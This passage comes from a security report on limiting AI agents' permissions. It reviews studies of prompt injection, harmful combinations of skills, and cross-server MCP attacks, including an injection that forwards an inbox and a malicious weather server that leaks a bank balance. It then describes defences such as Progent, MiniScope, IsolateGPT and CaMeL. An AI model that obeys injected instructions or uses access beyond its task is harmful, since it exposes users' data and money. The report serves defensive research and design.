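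In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 560 pairs from 4,000 public skills. The combined functions of each pair could produce a harmful result, such as stolen credentials or damaged files. On average, each of three security scanners passed about 98% of the chosen skills. When an agent used the unmodified skills on requests that described only a harmless task, 17.0% of the pairs caused the harm the researchers were looking for. The few skills that failed a scan can't explain this rate, because even if each was in a different pair, a single scanner would have flagged only about 4% of the pairs.

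Random pairs caused harm in only 3.1% of cases, or about 17 out of 560. The 17.0% rate for chosen pairs therefore reflects what someone could achieve by looking for dangerous pairs, and is a poor guide to the risk in a typical collection of skills. When Zhou and colleagues altered the skills, the success rate for the chosen pairs rose to 52.3%, while 92–97% of the skills still passed, depending on the scanner.

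Zhou and colleagues argue that a combination of skills is safe only if every skill in it is safe, because each skill's capabilities remain available. The argument fails if one component restricts another, for example by requiring approval for refunds.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that looked for risky pairs without running most of them. Of 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry, 651 passed a check for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as being able to both read files and send data over the network. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the same check flagged 22.25% of them when applied to each pair's combined capabilities.

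A human reviewer, assisted by two language models, examined 200 of these warnings, and the results implied that only 18.2% of all the warnings were valid. One pair can trigger several warnings, so the estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky depends on a further assumption. This estimate is close to the 3.1% for random pairs in *Runaway Reaction*, but it comes from judging what pairs could do, whereas the 3.1% comes from running them.

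*When Safe Skills Collide* also contains evidence against attributing the harm to the combination of skills. In a test that repeated the same harmful request and varied only the installed skills, the agent complied most often when it had no skills, in 17 of 18 trials. An agent that can already run commands may not need a skill to do damage. Results also differed by model. On a related set of direct requests to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after downloading, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. A list of installed skills would therefore miss much of the risk.

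### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when an attacker controls some of the data an agent reads. In simulated applications, the agent does office tasks such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. Some of the emails, files and web pages that its tools return contain injected instructions. The tools work correctly, but harm occurs when text from one tool changes how the agent uses another.

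Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal in the same application area:

| Area | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has three main measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. If an agent completes the user's task cleanly in 60 of 100 cases, carries out the attacker's goal in 25 and does neither in 15, its utility under attack is 60% and its targeted attack success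 rate is 25%.

Fixed program code checks the results, such as whether money has left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge as well.

A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is secure. In the 2024 tests, less capable models often accepted the injected instructions but failed to carry them out, so the rate needs to be read together with benign utility. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases but always failed at one travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions. Wording also affected the success rate, which fell from 45.8% to 23.2% when the attack addressed the user by the wrong name.

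Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo, including to test defences. The benchmark has grown, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. AgentDyn is closer to the support assistant's job, since a customer's email asking to move an appointment is an outside instruction that the assistant should follow.

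### From one MCP server to another

An agent connected to several MCP servers may read text from one and then use a tool from another. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes "cross-server tool shadowing", in which instructions from a malicious server stay in the model's context and change how the agent uses a trusted server's tools. The malicious server does not need to call those tools. MCP does not enforce isolation between servers by default.

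In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) demonstrated harm from combined components using a bank server and a weather server they had modified to be malicious, both on the same computer. When Croce requested a forecast through the weather server, the agent read his bank balance and passed it to the weather server, which sent it to an outside address. The two servers had no direct connection. The application asked for approval before each call, and Croce gave it, so the attack depended on the user allowing a weather service to receive his bank balance. Croce and South tested a single case and did not measure a success rate.

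Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured rates with three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). They connected agents to between one and five MCP servers, one of which the attacker controlled. The cascade rate in the table is how often the attack also compromised other servers' operation.

| Connected servers | Attack success | Cascade rate |
|---|---|---|
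| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The increase fits the idea that every trusted server gives an attacker another set of tools to exploit. A company that connects a new server to an agent can therefore make an existing malicious server more dangerous, even if the new one is sound.

Maloyan and Namiot also blame MCP itself. They gave agents equivalent tools through direct function calls and found that attacks spreading from one tool provider to another succeeded 19.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% through MCP. MCP's lack of isolation doesn't easily explain this 41.6-point difference, because direct function calls also put all the results into one model's context unless a developer separates them. The paper's summary also gives the range of increases as 23–41%, although the smallest in its results is 16.6 points. The finding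 that risk rises with the number of servers doesn't depend on the comparison between MCP and direct function calls.

### What laboratory rates leave out

These experiments measure how often an attack succeeds once the researchers have set it up. The number of successful attacks in actual use also depends on how often attackers try. Suppose injections succeed against the support assistant 25% of the time and the company receives 2,000 emails a day. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, the company can expect a successful attack about every 20 days. If one in 100,000 does, it can expect one about every 200 days. The experiments provide the 25% success rate but not the share of emails that contain injections. A vulnerability report such as the one on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, can show that an attack path existed in a real product, but it doesn't provide that share either.

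The rates could be too high or too low. Researchers choose cases in which harm is possible, and their sandboxes often lack the monitoring and approval steps that a company might use. But a real attacker can study one target and keep trying. Random pairs of skills are also not a good model of what people install, since users tend to choose skills that work together, and those skills may be easier to combine harmfully.

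Most tests also end after one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. If a stranger's email led the support assistant to save a false note in its memory, and the note caused a wrong refund a month later, a single-session test would record no harm.

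## Experiments on permission limits and isolation

The experiments on combined components mostly left every link in place and measured how often harm got through. A company can also remove a link, for example by stopping the billing agent from reading tickets, or narrow it so that fewer actions or less data can pass along it. Removing a link usually ends a useful function too, so most research is about narrowing links.

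*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can limit an agent's privileges. For each level, the table gives an invented limit for the support system.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The assistant has tools for lookups, replies, bookings and tickets, and no others |
| Invocation | It can use the booking tool only while it handles a booking request |
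| Arguments | It can look up only the record of the person who wrote the email |
| Data | The lookup returns the status of an order but not the home address |
| Delegation | The billing agent can refund only the order that the ticket names |

Agents are poor at limiting their own privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several software frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. Researchers have therefore built systems that enforce limits outside the model.

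### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker follows a policy, which is a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool under certain conditions. A rule might allow the email tool to send messages only to one address. The checker applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It is ordinary program code, so the wording of an email can't change its decision. When it blocks a call, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

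Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them and updates them during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever tasks are listed in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. The policy model reads the user's request and allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes to allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
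3. The lookup returns the name "alice". The policy model now limits Slack posts to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads 20 recent emails, one of which contains an injection telling it to forward the inbox to an outside address.
5. If the injection also fools the policy model, the model proposes to allow sending email. Progent recognises this as another expansion and asks for approval. If the approver refuses, the checker blocks the forwarding.
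6. The agent posts the summary to Slack, which the policy allows.

Progent distinguishes the two kinds of change with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions can ever hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise it is an expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same. This gives a partial answer to the safety question of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, since no new right can appear without approval. But it doesn't guarantee that the policy was right to begin with.

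Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. GPT-4o wrote the policies in all four tests below.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
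| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

When there was no attack, the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues report no added time or token use, although each task needs extra model calls to write and update the policy.

These results don't test the solver's guarantee. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, so the solver could not have stopped anything. The drop to 1.0% therefore came from GPT-4o writing good rules and the checker enforcing them. With a policy that never changed after the first step, the rate was 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion brought it slightly below 1.0%. Human review brought it to zero, but a good result was certain because the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or accept an attacker's address.

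An attacker who knows about Progent could aim the injection at the policy model instead. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks, including one that told the model to allow every tool, and the success rate rose only marginally. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

The main weakness of any such system is that its rules can be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes when writing them, and that malicious tool results might cause an update to loosen the policies. The solver guards against this last problem only if somebody reviews the expansions properly. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that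 a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't.

Permission rules also allow some harmful actions. Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They reasonably argue that false information about hotels would mislead a person too, but the billing agent faces the same problem when a ticket contains a plausible lie about a broken kettle.

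These results are also hard to apply to the support system because Progent assumes that the user who sets the task is honest. The support assistant gets its tasks from strangers' emails, so a policy model that read them would be taking instructions from a possible attacker. If Progent still reduced successful attacks by the same proportion as in the first AgentDojo test, one every 20 days would become about one every 800 days.

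The company would instead need fixed rules, which Progent also supports and which override the rules the model writes. One rule could limit lookups to the record that matches the sender's address. This would reduce the customer data that outside senders could reach, provided the mail system can detect forged addresses. Another could limit refunds to the original payment card and the price paid. This would stop a stranger from redirecting money to a new account, but a customer could still get a refund for a false complaint.

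*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) limits a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any text from the code repository, and sub-agents can receive only part of that authority. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) first makes a plan from the trusted task and the list of tools. Program code then compares each tool call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit, so the usual check takes little compute.

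*SkillScope* (2026) applies task-based limits to agent skills. It classified 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) as having more privileges than their tasks required. With its limits in place, these skills triggered 88.56% fewer excessive actions, and legitimate tasks still worked. This is evidence that narrowing permissions also works outside AgentDojo, although the developers tested their own system here too.

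### MiniScope: permissions derived from the task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already offer, so nobody has to write a policy. It gets the operations each scope allows from the service's documentation, and ranks one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same operations and more. Scope names aren't a reliable guide, since in Google Calendar they sometimes suggest the opposite order.

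Several scopes may allow the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations. MiniScope chooses the set with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

Here x_v is 1 if MiniScope requests scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope allows. The requested scopes must together cover every operation in the agent's plan.

Suppose a booking requires checking free times and adding an appointment. A "free times" scope allows two operations, and an "edit events" scope allows ten, including both that the booking needs. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately would mean requesting both scopes, whose operation counts add up to 12. MiniScope would request only "edit events", which has a count of 10.

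The permission set with the lowest total weight isn't always the safest, because counting operations gives deleting a calendar the same weight as reading its name. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether only one set has the lowest weight. If two sets tie and neither contains the other, "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute their own weights, so a company can give deletion a higher weight but must decide how much higher.

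The paper follows a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event:

1. The agent plans to list and read messages. MiniScope asks the user for read-only access to Gmail, and the user agrees.
2. The email contains an injected sentence telling the agent to delete it after replying.
3. The agent's new plan includes both sending and deleting. MiniScope works out that this needs full access to Gmail and asks again.
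4. The user refuses, and the task ends.

The agent gets a session token and never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope attaches the credentials to a call only after checking that the user has granted the necessary permission.

The example also shows a weakness in MiniScope, which bundled permission to send email with permission to delete. The user wanted a reply, so they would have expected a request to send email, and a user in a hurry might well have accepted both. The careful user in the example prevented the deletion but didn't get the reply sent either.

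Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with the permissions of ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and with requests written by a language model. They compared it with an agent with no limits and one whose permissions GPT-5 chose.

| Task | No limits | MiniScope | GPT-5 chooses permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service, one operation | 2.92 s | 3.04 s | 6.49 s |
| One service, several operations | 4.42 s | 4.54 s | 10.20 s |
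| Several services, several operations | 4.91 s | 5.23 s | 20.50 s |

These times exclude the user's response time, which would often be longer than any of them. For tasks across several services, having GPT-5 choose the permissions also used about 50,000 extra tokens per request, which cost $0.063. Commercial models found the minimal permissions in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%, which is another reason to be careful with policies that a language model writes.

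The design of Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope guarantees that it carries out a call only if the call falls within a permission the user has granted. They did not measure attack success, but they applied the method to nine connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found that six requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete messages, although its interface described it as read-only.

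MiniScope's limits are coarser than Progent's. Permission to send email covers every recipient, so an injection that only changes the recipient's address would get through. For the scheduling vendor, MiniScope might determine that bookings don't need every calendar operation, but it couldn't limit the token to the 12 relevant calendars out of 40 unless the calendar service offered a scope that narrow.

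The protection also depends on how users answer the prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on the user's habits. A user who always clicks "always allow" soon stops seeing prompts, but the permissions carry over into every later session. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping privileges low over time. An agent can pass every check and still have far more access after a year than its current work requires.

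### IsolateGPT: applications behind a hub

Even with limits on tool calls, the output of every tool enters the same model's context, which is how the malicious weather server could get an agent to hand over a bank balance. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each application its own language model, memory and operating-system process. These units, called spokes, can exchange messages only through a central hub. The programs that pass the messages contain no language model, so injected text can't change where messages are sent.

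In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to email an annual report from a cloud drive to John Doe.

1. A planner in the hub decides that the task needs the email application and probably the cloud drive.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke finds that it needs a file. It asks the hub for that function without learning which application will provide it.
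4. The hub replies with the format for the request and the answer, and discards any message that doesn't fit.
5. The email spoke sends the request. After the user approves it, the hub passes it to the cloud-drive spoke, and the file comes back after another approval.
6. The user approves the email before it goes out.

The hub warns the user if a spoke requests something that the hub's plan didn't include. If an injection told the email application to fetch a medical record from the cloud drive during a booking task, the request would look out of place. But the warning might not appear if the task already needed the drive and the injection only named a different file.

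Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had no isolation. They report that IsolateGPT stopped the deliberate attacks and accidental leaks in their tests, and that both versions completed the same tasks in LangChain's benchmarks. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of the queries. The 2024 work is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that isolating applications from each other was feasible, but it doesn't show how well isolation would withstand attacks on today's agents.

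In newer tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for a system with one coordinator and six specialised agents. Before they added Progent, attacks on this system succeeded slightly less often than attacks on a single agent, and it also completed slightly fewer tasks. They suggest that the separation between the agents caused both differences, though they didn't test this directly.

The separation takes up the user's time and attention. Attaching one file can take several approvals, including one for asking which function is available. Users can save their preferences, but every saved approval reopens a link that the isolation had closed. Software can check messages with a fixed form, such as a date or a number, but a person still has to read free text.

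IsolateGPT also doesn't protect an application from harmful content that the application itself reads. The support assistant reads mail, looks up customers and sends replies as a single application, so a stranger could still extract another customer's address without any message between spokes. To prevent this, the company would have to put the lookup in a separate component and limit what the mail-reading part can request from it.

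The ticket link between the support assistant and the billing agent is similar. The two are already separate, but their permitted interface carries free text that a stranger may have influenced. The company could replace that text with a form containing an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The billing agent would then no longer read strangers' instructions, although the assistant could still enter a false amount. All of this assumes that the isolation holds, but isolation failed in several incidents in 2026.

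### CaMeL: a fixed program and labelled data

CaMeL separates instructions from data within a single task. A team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author of AgentDojo, proposed it in 2025. It builds on a pattern from Simon Willison in which one model plans and acts while another handles untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, it works as follows:

- A planning model sees the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
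- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. It can't send instructions back to the planning model.
- Each value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose an employee asks such a system to send a customer the invoice she requested in her latest email. The planning model writes a program that opens the email, extracts the order number, fetches the invoice and sends it to the customer's address on file. If the email also tells the agent to issue a refund, the system does not issue one, because the program has no such step.

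An attacker can still change the data. The email might contain somebody else's order number, and the program would then fetch the wrong invoice without departing from its plan. But if the invoice's label permits only staff and the person who placed the order to read it, the policy blocks the program from sending it to anybody else.

CaMeL makes Denning's lattice easier to apply to a language model. Its interpreter can track individual values instead of classifying a whole reply, because the planning model never reads the untrusted text. Labels still have to be accurate, and someone has to write policies that use them properly.

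CaMeL also checks where data came from, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email. An injection could still send confidential data in a plausible message, because the sandbox checks only whether email is allowed. The paper does criticise CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program.

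The plan's strictness is a drawback for some tasks. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness and requires changes to its internal design. In their example of Alice's to-do list, the steps are in the email, so a program written from the user's request alone can't include them. Progent can complete the task by expanding its policy, but then someone has to judge whether the expansion came from Alice or from an attacker. Tests with legitimate instructions in outside text, such as those in AgentDyn, are therefore especially important for these systems.

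CaMeL also assumes a trusted request, which the support assistant doesn't have. The company's developers could get around this by writing the programs themselves, one each for bookings, refunds and general questions. The quarantined model would choose among them and fill in the details. An injection could lead it to pick the wrong program or enter false values, but not to invent new steps. The assistant would become less adaptable, which is the usual tradeoff. Kim and colleagues rank developer-defined workflows as less flexible than model-defined ones, and warn that attackers can more easily redirect the flexible kind.

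### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The case for more conventional controls is based mainly on how they work, not on experiments with agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend many of these controls, but their guidance is expert advice and reports no measured effects.

They want each agent to have a separate identity and both sides of every connection between agents to authenticate themselves. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) similarly argues for managed identities with role-based permissions. It warns that an agent without them may reach data beyond its intended permissions, and that one misconfigured permission can matter more when a workflow spans several systems.

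If the support assistant and the billing agent shared an account, an injection could make the assistant issue a refund directly. Separate accounts prevent this and allow the logs to record which agent took each action. However, the two agents are still linked through tickets, and the billing agent could still pay a false refund under its own valid identity.

The agencies advise replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. They want agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and to prove their identity again before every privileged call. They also advise granting extra rights for a subtask only until the subtask ends.

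Short credential lifetimes mainly help against theft. Suppose the company replaced the assistant's permanent key for the scheduling vendor with keys that each worked for five minutes and one booking. A thief who copied one would have little time to use it. An injection would still succeed, because it takes effect while the agent is working and holds a valid credential.

A company should ask which actions the system will perform for an agent, as well as which secrets the agent holds. MiniScope, for example, keeps the user's credentials away from the agent but still uses them on its behalf, so an agent can cause harm with a credential it has never seen. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however good it is at evading detection, and this is right if no credential exists for the action.

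### Outbound limits and read-only access

An outbound network limit lets a component connect only to addresses on an approved list. It might have stopped the malicious weather server from sending out the bank balance. It would have helped less if the server had run on the attacker's machine instead of the user's, because the balance would have left the company as an ordinary forecast request. The agencies include outbound connections among the actions that may need human review when a mistake would have serious consequences.

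The support assistant must be able to send email, so limiting its network access leaves the most obvious route for leaks open. Letting it reply only to the sender doesn't help either, since the sender may be the attacker. To protect other customers' addresses, the company has to limit what the assistant can look up.

A component with read-only access cannot alter an asset but can still disclose it, as with the customer database. It can also help another component make changes. In the skill-composition study, read-only skills found the targets that other skills then changed.

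The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to logs, which is easy to justify because few agents need to edit logs and an attacker would want to. They also advise dividing work among roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. This limits what each agent can do but creates handoffs between roles, and the support system's refund path runs through one.

### Human approval

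The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents adds little protection if they all use the same model and read the same misleading ticket.

People may approve requests out of habit, and the weather-server attack worked only because the user approved every call. The support assistant in the earlier example handles 2,000 emails a day. If 18–60% of them needed a confirmation, as in MiniScope's simulation, a person working eight hours would face 360 to 1,200 requests, or one every 24 to 80 seconds, which is too little time for most people to investigate a refund claim.

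In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval. If every email led to one update, that would mean 120 requests a day, or one every four minutes, which is more realistic but still tedious. The Progent and MiniScope rates come from different tasks and count different things, so they don't show that Progent would need fewer approvals in the same job.

The company could require approval only for refunds over £100. An attacker who discovered the threshold would then ask for £99, perhaps many times. A daily limit of £1,000 on automatic refunds would cap each day's loss without needing anyone's judgement, but it would delay honest customers on days with many returns.

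If a supervisor reads only the assistant's summary of a claim, the assistant can influence the decision meant to control it. Parisel counts this among the dangerous combinations that a design should exclude. Showing the supervisor the original email and the payment record would give her some independent evidence, but she would have more to read.

### Choosing among the controls

The agencies also recommend dividing systems into segments to limit how far damage can spread, isolating high-risk agents in separate domains, and strictly controlling anything one agent hands to another. They advise giving an agent little access at first, extending it gradually, and withdrawing access after failures. Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that standard, the support system's billing agent should not issue refunds. The company could instead have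 it prepare refunds for an employee to issue.

A company that wants to keep the agent needs to decide where a control would help most. Parisel presents his analysis of combined permissions as a complement to systems such as Progent and MiniScope. The analysis can identify risky combinations before anyone deploys the agents, so the company can add a check, an approval or a narrower permission at those points. It is a mistake to judge a control only by the calls it examines because, as *Trust Is Not a Score* points out, each call may be permitted even though the evidence behind it is out of date.

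Controls also add components that belong in the inventory. IsolateGPT's hub handles all traffic between applications and keeps a record of the user's conversations with them. MiniScope's credential store holds the credentials for every connected service. If either component fails, the agents stop working. An attacker who compromises either one can do more damage than by compromising most of the agents it was meant to restrain.

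The table lists the effect of each control on the three relations from the start of the report.

| Control | What the component can affect | What can influence it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | Narrows it to permitted tools and arguments; leaves harmful calls that fit the rules | Leaves it | Adds the checker and the model that writes the rules |
| Scopes derived from the task (MiniScope) | Narrows it to granted scopes; leaves every recipient and record within them | Leaves it | Adds the credential store |
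| Isolated applications (IsolateGPT) | Cuts direct access to other applications; leaves each application's own tools | Narrows messages between applications; leaves outside content that each one reads | Adds the hub |
| Fixed program with labelled data (CaMeL) | Narrows it to planned steps and permitted data flows | Cuts the influence of outside text on the plan; leaves false values | Adds the interpreter, labels and policies |
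| Separate identities | Cuts the use of other agents' permissions | Narrows it by excluding impostors; leaves misleading text from genuine agents | Adds the identity service |
| Short-lived credentials | Narrows the time in which a stolen credential works; leaves misuse during the task | Leaves it | Adds the service that issues credentials |
| Outbound network limits | Cuts disclosure to unlisted addresses; leaves permitted channels such as email | Narrows it by blocking unlisted websites; leaves incoming mail | Leaves it |
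| Read-only access | Cuts alteration; leaves disclosure | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Human approval | Narrows it to approved actions; leaves mistaken approvals | Leaves it | Adds the approver |

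## Measurements and surveys of deployed systems

A company can't limit permissions on connections it doesn't know about. Researchers have scanned public MCP servers and skills to find out how much access they offer agents. The evidence on what companies have connected, and how much of it they have recorded, is much weaker and comes mostly from security firms.

### Published tools and downloaded tools

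Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 MCP tools from 19,388 public servers for *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein classed 36% of them as action tools, which can edit files, send emails or make payments. The rest only read or analyse data. But the share of action tools in downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools and 45% of the downloads. A catalogue of published tools therefore understates how much the tools people install can do.

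A language model sorted the tools. As a check, fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Errors at that rate could move the 36% by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the rise from 27% to 65%.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. They count installations, so a developer who sets up the same server on ten new machines may add ten downloads. They miss servers that run remotely and copies that companies store internally. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and he cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

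### What skills can do

Installing a skill lets its author influence how an agent uses its existing permissions, but it doesn't grant new ones. What the skill can do therefore depends on the session that loads it.

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody installs. A language model read each skill in full and listed every capability it found evidence for.

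| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands (direct commands to the operating system) | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |
| Accessing credentials and sending data | 6% |
| Accessing private data, reading untrusted content and sending data out | 10% |

Security researchers call the combination in the last row the "lethal trifecta". The support assistant also has this combination. The last two rows cover 397 and 628 skills, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces could manually review groups of that size.

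Screening for malware would miss most of these skills. The scanner flagged only 5.4% of the sample as malicious or suspicious. Of the 1,621 skills with the highest exposure scores, 1,306 had a benign verdict. The more popular skills in the sample carried risk slightly more often, so popularity is not a sign of safety either.

The study also compared what skills declare with what they can do. An author can list tools in a skill's metadata, but the list only pre-approves those tools and doesn't restrict the skill to them. It also has no term for credentials. Among the 6,061 skills with readable metadata, 770 listed any tools. Of those lists, 457 left out something the skill could do and 304 included something it didn't appear to need (157 did both). Only 166 matched, even though the comparison covered just the five kinds of capability that a list can express.

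Only 2.7% of the skills with readable metadata had an accurate list. This is a harsh way to score them, because lists were optional and about 30% of the skills had none of the capabilities that would make one important. Still, a company can't build an inventory from these lists. ClawHub's authors wrote them nearly twice as often as skillsmp's, but 88% of ClawHub's lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

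The capability figures were checked less than the verdicts on malice. Reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills rated benign and found no malicious ones, and 84% of 89 repeat scans gave the same verdict. Neither check measured how often the scanner was right about a skill's capabilities, such as sending data over the network. Running the skills in a sandbox didn't settle this, because a single run exercises little of a skill's code. Shell use appeared in about one run in twelve, but in the few tests with a control, the agent also used the shell without the skill. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

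### Broad access and excessive access

A skill may need broad access to do its job. *SkillGuard* (2026) hand-labelled 1,260 skills and classed 53% of the permissions they required as "dangerous". A skill that deploys software, for example, can hardly avoid running commands. The 50% figure for shell commands therefore shows how much a compromised or badly written skill could do, but it doesn't show that half of all skills violate the principle of least privilege.

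*SkillScope* comes closer to measuring that. It tested whether a task permitted each action and whether the task still worked without that action, and found excessive privileges in 9.6% of 68,312 skills. One skill for tracking a user's working sessions and drawing a chart also instructed the agent to send the report, network settings and the machine's command history to an outside Telegram account.

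The researchers audited 300 of the flagged skills by hand, and the results implied that about 94% of all 6,590 findings were valid. On a separate set of 200 labelled skills, the tool found 95 of the 100 that had excessive privileges. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the true number is roughly 6,500 (6,590 × 0.94 ÷ 0.95). This estimate assumes the labelled skills are typical, which is uncertain because the researchers chose equal numbers with and without excessive privileges.

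Definitions can change a count as much as the choice of sample. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reported 52 skills that accessed credential stores, keys or tokens, which it counted as examples of privilege escalation. Pandey and colleagues' later figure of 13%, or about 820 skills, covers any evidence that a skill could reach credentials, including for legitimate purposes.

### MCP servers without a lock

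A remote MCP server should check who is calling before it runs a tool. To see how many do, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026). They sent each address the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 answered as MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
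|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers and found that all but one were MCP servers, so the scan identified its targets accurately. It is less clear how much harm the open servers could do. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample, most of which were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer system, which was online without authentication. Anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

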